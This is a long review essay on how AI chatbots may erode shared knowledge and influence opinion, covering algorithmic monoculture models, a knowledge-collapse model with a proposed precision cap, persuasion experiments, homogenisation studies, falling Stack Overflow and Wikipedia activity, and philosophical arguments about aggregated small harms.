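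The loss has two causes. First, when both firms use the same list, the one that hires second has to take the list's second choice. Its own recruiters would often have a different favourite who was still free, and on average that person is better. Second, a more accurate rival hires the best candidate more often, leaving a worse pool for whoever hires second. Each firm counts its own gain from the algorithm and ignores the loss it causes the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever a ranking method has these two properties, there is some algorithm, more accurate than the recruiters, that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off.

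The loss can be very small. In the example above it is about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 percent in one case, and in another, with three firms, the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. In every case, a sufficiently accurate algorithm beats the recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan also make a point that bears directly on harm thresholds, which is that the loss can occur without a breakdown or sudden shock, so it could continue at a low level without anybody noticing.

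### How bad a monoculture can get

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) gives an upper limit. When each firm chooses its ranking selfishly and none can gain by switching alone, the firms together still get at least half of the best total value they could reach. This holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings.

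The proof compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those hired when each firm chooses selfishly. If earlier firms have already taken at least half of the value that the best arrangement would produce, that value still counts toward the total. Otherwise, most of it remains available, and firms could get it by switching rankings. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing about as well.

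Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but a limit of half still allows a large loss, and they show that some cases come close to it. The limit holds only if each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a system violates this badly enough, no limit exists. Candidates must also never have negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows employees who cost more than they produce, so the total can go from a gain to a loss. The limit would not cover a shared source with a systematic bias on some subject, such as one that reverses the truth about a vaccine.

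Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further in defending monoculture, although Raghavan helped start the worry about it. They point out that human recruiters make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents. Firms can also choose how they hire, and if all its rivals rely on one algorithm, a firm gains by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooks.

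Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can contain the variety that people fear losing. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates applied to firms that used a shared algorithm, separate algorithms, or one algorithm that averaged all the separate scores. Firms using the averaging algorithm hired the best people, those using separate algorithms came close behind, and those using the ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that averaging may not be practical, since somebody still has to produce the separate judgments. This matters for the chatbot because it depends on people who write things down independently, but gives them less reason to do so.

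The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns exploration, meaning trying options whose quality is still uncertain. Imagine two treatments for a disease, where the better one happens to fail in its first few patients. If everyone follows the same record of results, everyone switches to the other treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If several hospitals keep separate records, some will probably have better luck with the better treatment. They prove that, given enough time, separate groups that always choose what looks best are more likely than one group sharing everything to generate the evidence that identifies the better option.

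They then give reasons to think the problem is manageable. Search engines and streaming services deliberately show some results that look second-best to learn about them. A small minority of users with unusual tastes or a liking for risk can explore enough for everybody. And in hiring, two firms can't employ the same person, so most firms have to look further down the list.

That last protection doesn't exist for knowledge, because a million people can believe the same explanation at once and none of them has to move on to the second-best one. Hedden and Raghavan note that their arguments about hiring may not carry over to fields without this kind of competition. So their paper is stronger on jobs and loans than as a defence of a country where most adults ask the same chatbot.

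### When nobody maintains general knowledge

In both of these models, the stock of information is fixed. Voters always have their 60 percent, and recruiters never forget how to judge a candidate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which that stock can change. This model is closest to the chatbot case because it covers what happens when people stop doing the work that the public record depends on.

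General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as when someone will need their money, concerns one person's situation. A good investment needs both, and learning tends to produce both. Someone who works through a finance textbook finds out what they want from their savings, and may also answer a stranger's question on a forum. The learner benefits from understanding their own needs but receives almost nothing for answering the question.

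The AI in the model gives personal recommendations. It doesn't add to general knowledge. Time passes in periods, with a new generation of identical people in each. Every person chooses how much effort, e, to put into learning, and their expected benefit is

U = v × G(X) + w × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

where

- X is the precision of the general knowledge that the community has inherited, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own situation (precision is high when estimates fall close to the truth);
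- G is the probability that an estimate with a given precision is close enough to be useful;
- v is the value of getting only the general part right, and w is the extra value of getting both right;
- α, which is above 1, sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

Knowing only about one's own situation is worth nothing in this formula, as with a doctor who notes every symptom but has no idea what diseases exist. The personal part comes from three sources:

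Y = s + b × e + τ

Here, s is what the person knows at the start, b is how much they learn about themselves per unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's recommendation.

People increase their effort until the last bit costs as much as it brings in:

e^(α − 1) = w × b × G(X) × g(Y)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and g(Y) is how much a little more personal precision raises the chance of success. g(Y) shrinks as Y grows, because someone who already has a good answer gains little from a better one. A more precise AI therefore reduces effort. More general knowledge increases effort, because it makes facts about one's own situation more useful. The equation leaves out the person's contribution to general knowledge because, among so many people, it is too small to affect anyone's decision.

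General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

X(next) = 1 / (D + 1 / (X + c × N × e))

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, c is how much each unit of their effort adds to general knowledge, and D is how much the world changes in a period. New diseases and financial products make old knowledge less accurate, so it decays unless someone updates it. For example, if D is 0.1, X starts at 5 and nobody makes any effort, X falls to 3.3, 2.5 and 2.0 over three periods. To keep X at 5, the community has to add 5 units every period.

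Whether a more precise AI leads to gradual decline or collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, which equals 1/(α − 1) in this model. With an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent smaller reward reduces effort by about a third.

When the elasticity is below 4, a more precise AI lowers general knowledge, but knowledge still settles at a positive level from any starting point above zero. When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts above a tipping point keeps a high level of knowledge. A community that starts below it has so little general knowledge that people gain little from learning, so they learn less and knowledge falls to zero. The threshold is 4 because, when general knowledge X is very small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional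 to X raised to half the elasticity. Above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than required effort as X falls, so people don't learn enough to maintain the community's knowledge.

A more precise AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a critical precision, no community can sustain the high level of general knowledge, and all of them eventually fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI's recommendations are still precise, but they are useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply them.

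A court could not trace the injury to any one person, because each person's reduced effort has an effect close to zero and those who bear the loss may not yet be born. Given the knowledge it inherits, each generation is better off with the AI than without it. It is worse off only because earlier generations, who also acted sensibly, left it less knowledge.

### A limit on the AI's precision

In this model, people's long-run welfare rises with the AI's precision up to a point and then falls. At first, the benefit of better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Once people have nearly all the personal information they need, more precision helps them little, and the loss outweighs the benefit. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a short summary for policymakers from MIT's Stone Center, calls the best level of precision the "sweet spot".

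Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that adds random noise to the AI's recommendations. The regulator first blocks the recommendations, so that people go back to learning and the stock of knowledge rises above the tipping point. It then allows them again but permanently caps their precision at the best level. A community with plenty of knowledge can skip the block, and an AI that is less precise than the best level needs no cap. If knowledge has already fallen too far, even a complete ban won't bring it back.

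Unlike the threshold in SB 53, the cap applies to what the AI can do, so a regulator wouldn't need to find a victim or an incident. But the regulator would have to know the critical precision, at which collapse becomes certain, and a mistake could do serious harm. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for very large communities, the best precision approaches 1/α of that level. Collapse requires an α below 1.25, so the best precision is more than 80 percent of the critical one. A cap set 25 percent above the best precision would exceed the critical level.

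Their way of measuring welfare also understates the harm of the ban. It averages people's welfare over an unlimited future, so any finite period counts for nothing, even if people get worse medical advice during it. The cap would also worsen advice, though to a lesser degree, for as long as it lasted. A patient who received a wrong answer because a regulator had added noise to it would be an identifiable victim with a traceable injury, whereas the harm the cap is meant to prevent has no such victims.

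### Disputes over the assumptions

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Robbins objects to the model's assumption that people are identical. Everyone in the model learns for private gain and stops when that gain disappears, but real communities also contain people who maintain knowledge for other reasons. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human society studied have spent their later years supporting the young and passing on what they know. Senior engineers who write documentation and retired doctors who teach might do the same for general knowledge.

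Acemoglu and colleagues' equations suggest that this matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the community has to add 5 units every period to keep X at 5. Suppose everyone else stops learning, but a devoted minority keeps adding half a unit, a tenth of what is needed. Knowledge then settles at 2 instead of falling to zero, and the probability of getting the general part right drops from 97 percent to 84 percent. That is a real loss, but one a country could tolerate. It depends on the minority continuing to contribute, however, and the example doesn't cover whether AI would discourage them too, for instance by leaving them with fewer students.

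AI could also be a source of general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues discuss as "synthetic data". They agree that AI creates something new in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as games and formal mathematical proof. When they add a steady supply of AI-generated knowledge to the model, total collapse no longer occurs, for the same reason as with Robbins's grandmothers. But a more precise AI still leaves the community with less knowledge than it would otherwise have.

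Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this understates what AI can add to shared knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI can also help an engineer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that each hour of human effort adds more to what everyone knows. If such contributions grow as AI improves, general knowledge could rise with the AI's precision. Acemoglu and colleagues hold the supply of synthetic data fixed while precision rises, so their result doesn't rule this out. They also consider AI that gets better at pooling what people learn, and find that knowledge still declines unless the pooling improves very fast. The optimistic case looks strong for protein structures and proofs, but is weaker for local news or nurses' practical experience, where somebody has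 to be present to find things out.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably differs between fields. Doctors and lawyers must train to get a licence, whatever an AI can do, and Acemoglu and colleagues agree that such requirements make collapse less likely. Falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia fits the model but doesn't establish whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that received AI assistants at different times. They warn that this would measure only the short-run effect of AI on public contributions, while collapse depends on behaviour over many years.

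Other models give some indication of how much the outcome depends on a harmful feedback loop. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) builds on the fact that AI models can deteriorate when developers train them on AI-generated text. If this deterioration occurs, introducing AI can reduce total welfare, including on tasks that people had good reason to do themselves; otherwise, welfare stays the same or rises. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of a population that can copy from an AI. Easy copying reduces original learning, so it brings no lasting benefit unless people learn for themselves when a copied answer fails. That remedy doesn't work in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because one person's renewed effort can't restore knowledge that the whole community has stopped maintaining.

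Few of the critics support the cap. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no company will make its product worse while competitors don't. They also argue that governments would struggle to agree on a limit because accuracy has many dimensions and is hard to verify abroad. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict how people may give advice. The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, adds that the United States, and to a lesser extent the United Kingdom, earn much of their income from finance, media and data services that profit from personal predictions, so their governments would be limiting one of their main advantages.

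The original paper also covers the alternative that Kallel and El Louadi prefer, which is to pool what people learn more effectively through forums, open archives and professional networks. In the main model, this raises welfare at every level of AI precision and makes collapse less likely. It harms no user, and one country can do it alone. Even so, pooling everything in one place has risks. In Hedden and Raghavan's example of the two treatments, sharing all results made the group less likely to find the better one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, found that learning gets worse on at least one subject when a single global system for combining information replaces several specialised ones. On these results, governments would do better to support many separate archives and forums than to build one national knowledge base.

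## What has been measured, and what is too small to detect

The unmeasured elasticity in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is one of many gaps in the evidence on AI and shared knowledge. Researchers know fairly well how far a chatbot can move someone's opinion in one conversation. They have some evidence on whether AI makes people's work more alike, and less on how it affects the public record. The National Board of Trade Sweden, which argues that EU law overlooks these collective risks, concedes that evidence of their effects on trade is still limited.

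### One conversation with a persuasive chatbot

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, they moved about 9 points toward the model's side under average conditions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and would move those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

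The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than any rhetorical technique did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Under average conditions 16 percent of the claims were inaccurate, and in the most persuasive set-up nearly 30 percent were. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. People who changed their minds in these chats may also have picked up false beliefs.

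Persuasion is harder when people already have firm views. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that about a third of that effect remained a month later. For comparison, it puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the shift averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

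Researchers disagree about whether conversing with an AI persuades people more than reading a message it wrote. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive or customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same kind of model.

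Two follow-ups in 2026 tested how long the effect lasts and whether it changes what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among participants who replied when contacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

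In the other follow-up, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions. A short chat with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so an opinion survey would miss some of AI's political influence.

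### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

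The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary within the group). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also calculated how each would change a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.36, so the true effect could easily be zero.

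The chatbot rarely brought up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations with the group it was trying to persuade, and 40 percent of that group never saw a mention. Frequency did not seem to be the whole problem, since a passing remark is much weaker than an argument, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded than others.

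Some features of this trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features made persuasion harder, since the chatbot was told to be restrained and had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might be more persuasive, but users would be more likely to notice.

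Chatbots have even fewer opportunities to persuade people about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation.

Studies of real elections also give sceptics some support. After the 2024 US presidential election, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation measurably changed the result, partly because there was little data on how it affects voters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI-generated content from that year's elections around the world and found that about half involved no intent to deceive.

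Older studies of social media found that false news mainly reached a small minority of users. Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that 1 percent of the Twitter users they followed accounted for 80 percent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 US campaign. Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that exposure to Russia's covert accounts in the same campaign was almost as concentrated and had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or votes.

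These findings are strong evidence against the fear that large numbers of fakes will sway an electorate. They are less informative about a chatbot that most adults consult every day. Fake news sites and covert accounts mostly reach people on the fringe who look for that kind of material, whereas a popular chatbot reaches the mainstream, including people who pay little attention to politics. If it has an effect, it is more likely to be a tiny change in a very large number of people.

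### The arithmetic of a 0.1-point shift

Suppose that a widely used chatbot shifts the vote in a close two-way race by 0.1 percentage points, from 50 to 50.1 percent. The most reliable way to find out would be a trial in which one group of voters uses the chatbot and another does not. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of the vote without the chatbot and d is the shift to detect. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that really exists. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.001, this gives

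n = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.000001 = 3.92 million

The trial would need almost 8 million people in total, about a hundred times as many as took part in the largest persuasion experiments. Yet in an election with 150 million voters, a shift of 0.1 points is 150,000 votes. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Shift in the vote | People needed in each group | Votes shifted among 150 million |
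|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | 7.5 million |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 1.5 million |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 750,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.92 million | 150,000 |
| 0.01 points | 392 million | 15,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of people a trial needs, so trials become impractical for shifts that still move more than enough votes to matter. The trial in the last row would need more people than there are voters.

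The trial of hidden persuasion had a standard error of 1.36 points, so it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift in the imaginary vote only if the shift was at least 3.8 points (2.8 × 1.36). Among 150 million voters, that is 5.7 million votes. Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Ordinary polls would not reliably detect such an effect either, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points.

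A regulator could estimate a small shift without observing it by multiplying the number of exposures by the effect of each, much as Anterola and colleagues estimated the cost of cybercrime. If one openly persuasive conversation shifts a vote by 21 points, about 0.5 percent of voters, or 700,000 people, would need to have one just before voting to shift the overall vote by 0.1 points. If the effect had time to fade as much as it did in the contest with the debaters, nearly 5 million people would need to have one. Both figures are probably too low for a presidential race, where people's minds are harder to change, and chatbots arguing for the other side would cancel some of the effect.

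Estimates like this depend on the accuracy of their inputs, and an effect too small for any trial to detect might not exist, or might run the other way. Ordinary events, such as a newspaper's front page or a candidate's bad debate, could also shift a vote by 0.1 points without anyone thinking the state should step in. The calculation therefore can't show that a chatbot has done any harm. It does show that a harm threshold requiring proof of a changed result would almost never apply to a shift of less than about a point, however many votes were involved.

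### Better work that looks more alike

A loss of variety is harder to define than persuasion, which has a direction that researchers can test for. Still, several studies have found that AI improves each person's work while making the group's work more similar. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises three from 2024. In the best known, by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. Moon and colleagues found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4, and Anderson and colleagues found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT clustered together.

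*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examined what happens as more people in a population work with the same AI. Individual quality rose and effort fell, but the group's work became less varied as adoption increased. Giving people finer control over the AI's contribution and using AIs that behaved differently from one another preserved some of the variety.

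In the largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later accepted by *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, which made up 0.75 percent of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers each year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI users who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier than non-users who did.

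Hao and colleagues measured variety by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent smaller area than samples of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they built on each other's work less often. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, which draws scientists toward those subjects.

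The 4.63 percent compares AI papers with other papers. Fewer than one in a hundred papers are AI papers, so the figure doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Most of the papers date from before chatbots, when "AI" meant methods for finding patterns in data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. They also found one result that points the other way, which is that the papers citing a given AI paper cover slightly more ground than those citing a given non-AI paper.

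Work can also look more alike without the ideas behind it becoming more alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for data analysis competitions. Programmers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable, and many choose 42 as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The share of programs with a seed that used 42 rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out in 2022 to 92 percent by May 2026. The code's wording also became more uniform, but Burtch found no overall loss of variety in the programs' approaches.

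Burtch's explanation is that people kept control of the choices they cared about and left the rest to the AI, for example by picking the method themselves and letting the AI name the variables. Kaggle also rewards contestants for doing something different. Even so, in contests with heavier AI use, approaches became slightly more alike by one of his two measures. He warns that people who trust the AI's judgment may also let it choose the approach. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a new tax is a good idea seems to be doing this, so his reassuring result about code may not hold for political opinions.

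Burtch also draws a lesson for regulators. Auditors usually check whether a recommendation is right and safe for the person who gets it. They would therefore approve every program that uses 42, without considering what happens when nearly everybody takes the same advice.

### Fewer questions, fewer visitors

The clearest evidence of a shrinking public record comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. The quality of posts, judged by readers' votes, did not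 change significantly, so the site lost good contributions along with bad ones.

Wikipedia shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Lyu and colleagues reported in 2025 that editing and reading had fallen more for new, popular articles on subjects ChatGPT covered well than for other articles. Later that year the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that human page views had fallen roughly 8 percent from the year before and attributed the drop to AI and social media. It worried that fewer visitors would mean fewer volunteers.

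These declines fit Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but counts of posts and page views don't measure how much knowledge was lost. Nothing is lost if someone asks a chatbot instead of a forum and the question already has a good public answer, but if it concerns new software that no one has written about, the next person who needs the answer will find nothing.

The quality of the private answers also matters. In November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active, but the nonprofit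 said it got comparable results on the website.

Errors like these suit a harm threshold better than most of the damage described in this section. Someone who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date has suffered an individual harm, and the chatbot's answer can be checked against the correct date. A regulator would still need to know how often the same people would have made mistakes using a search engine or a neighbour's advice, which the test did not measure.

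### What complaints leave out

Regulators often learn about a problem from the people it affects. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much regulators can learn from complaints about AI. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, pick out 575,000 about harm from AI, and sort those into categories.

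Complaints revealed some harms quickly. When OpenAI replaced an older model with GPT-5 in August 2025, posts from people grieving for the old chatbot rose sharply within days. But more than 70 percent of all the posts were about harm to the person writing, and posts about harm to society were rare. When Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks from MIT, three of the risks had no matching category, including environmental damage and the concentration of power. Damage to shared knowledge was easier to detect, since there were enough posts about political disinformation and floods of low-quality AI content to form their own categories.

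These proportions are rough. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the public at large. The researchers checked the model's labels for who was harmed on only 14 posts, and 13 were right. The low number of posts about society doesn't prove that such harm is rare because, as Rowe and colleagues note, it is hard for individuals to connect a large-scale harm to a particular AI product.

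The people affected often can't tell that anything has happened to them. In the experiments with debaters, people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). After eight weeks of hidden persuasion, participants rated their chatbot only 0.13 points higher than the control group did, on a five-point scale, for trying to persuade them. They trusted and used it about as much as the control group did, although they were slightly less keen to go on using it. Users of the chatbot that works well have no reason to complain.

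Velez and colleagues suggest examining the chatbot instead of its users. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the answers, so independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for a change in slant. That would take far fewer resources than a trial with 8 million voters, and it would not depend on anyone realising they had been misled. An audit would detect a company that began to favour one party, but it would miss the harm when accurate answers leave people with no reason to write for a forum. To see this effect, a regulator would have to monitor the forums. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia have public records of contributions from well before ChatGPT, so a baseline already exists for at least those two sites.

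## When many small harms add up: the debate in ethics

A regulator could measure how far contributions to Stack Overflow or Wikipedia had fallen. Whether the loss is serious enough to justify a law is a moral question, because almost everyone loses very little from each missing answer. A regulator who set a harm threshold that covered such a loss would be taking a side in a long dispute among philosophers about when small harms add up.

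Philosophers debate two ways that small harms might add up. Many acts can each do a little damage to the same person, who ends up badly hurt, or a great many people can each lose a little, so that nobody is badly hurt. Philosophers mostly agree that the badly hurt person has suffered a serious harm, though they disagree about what each contributor did wrong. They disagree much more about whether small losses to separate people amount to one large loss.

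### A thousand torturers

The best-known argument that tiny effects matter comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses one button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers the same severe pain, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

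Parfit uses the Harmless Torturers to argue against a principle many people accept, that an act can't be wrong because of its effects on others if nobody could ever notice those effects. On this principle, none of the torturers does anything wrong. He thinks that is absurd, since the victims suffer exactly as they did before.

Someone might defend the principle by saying that a pain nobody can notice is not a pain. Parfit answers with an argument about thirsty men and drops of water, which works the same way for the torturers. It starts from two assumptions:

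- A: a pain can't become worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice.
- B: if one pain is no worse than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, then the first is no worse than the third.

A implies that each of the thousand turns leaves the victim's pain no worse than it was just before. B then implies that the pain after the last turn is no worse than at the start. But it went from mild to severe, so A or B must be false. Parfit rejects A and believes that pain can get worse imperceptibly. Anyone who rejects B instead has to accept that a thousand turns can together make a pain much worse although none of them makes it worse. Either way, an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody notices.

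Parfit was less sure why each torturer does wrong. The reason could be that each adds a little pain to a thousand people, which makes a large total, or that each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. In 1984 he recommended the group explanation because of a case he called the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses the button once. Many people think he does nothing wrong. If they are right, the effect of one press can't be what makes the others' acts wrong.

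Four years later, Parfit (1988) changed his mind in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*. He argues that it can't matter whether the machines were already half-primed by other torturers or by a flash of lightning. The victims feel the same either way, so the objection to pressing the button must be the same too. On this view, people should ask what their own act adds.

Parfit also argued against using thresholds to dismiss small probabilities. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the engineers could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. A small risk is safe to ignore only if it affects few people and is seldom taken.

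In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible harms but rejected his arguments for it. She was thinking of the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed and sickened many people and allegedly did slight, unnoticed harm to many more.

Parfit thought that ordinary morality goes wrong here because it "works best in small communities". In a village, anyone who does great harm leaves at least one neighbour with a serious complaint, so looking for complaints is a good way to find harm. But a person whose acts slightly affect millions of people may do great harm and leave nobody with a serious complaint. The victim test in most AI laws also identifies harm by looking for someone with a serious complaint.

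However, every one of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain. The torturers example is a strong reason not to excuse an act because its effect on each person is tiny, but it gives no reason to think that a thousand slightly uncomfortable people are as badly off as one person in agony. Parfit recognised this in the 1988 draft, where he limits his claim to pairs of cases in which the victims end up equally badly off.

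### From car exhaust to culture

Joel Feinberg faced a problem with the same structure in law. Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, defends a version of Mill's harm principle. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, reports that Feinberg defines an accumulative harm as one that many people's actions bring about when no single person's action is enough to cause it. Air pollution is an example that is awkward for Feinberg's view. No car emits enough exhaust to hurt anyone, but the exhaust of many cars can make the air unhealthy. If the state may stop only people who harm others, it seems to have no reason to stop any particular driver.

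Feinberg's solution was for legislators to decide how much of an activity such as driving is tolerable in total and divide that amount among those who want to engage in it. A driver then does wrong by exceeding their fair share, even if the excess alone hurts nobody. Kernohan adds that individual rights are a poor basis for such rules. Someone with bad lungs can't point to any one driver who violated her rights, so the law has to rest on her interest in clean air.

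This solution applies only partly to the chatbot. Chemists can estimate how much exhaust a city's air can hold before people fall ill, but nobody knows how much copying would damage a country's public knowledge. Rationing each citizen's chatbot questions would be absurd. Shares make more sense for companies, which could each have a duty to help maintain the public record in proportion to how much their products draw on it.

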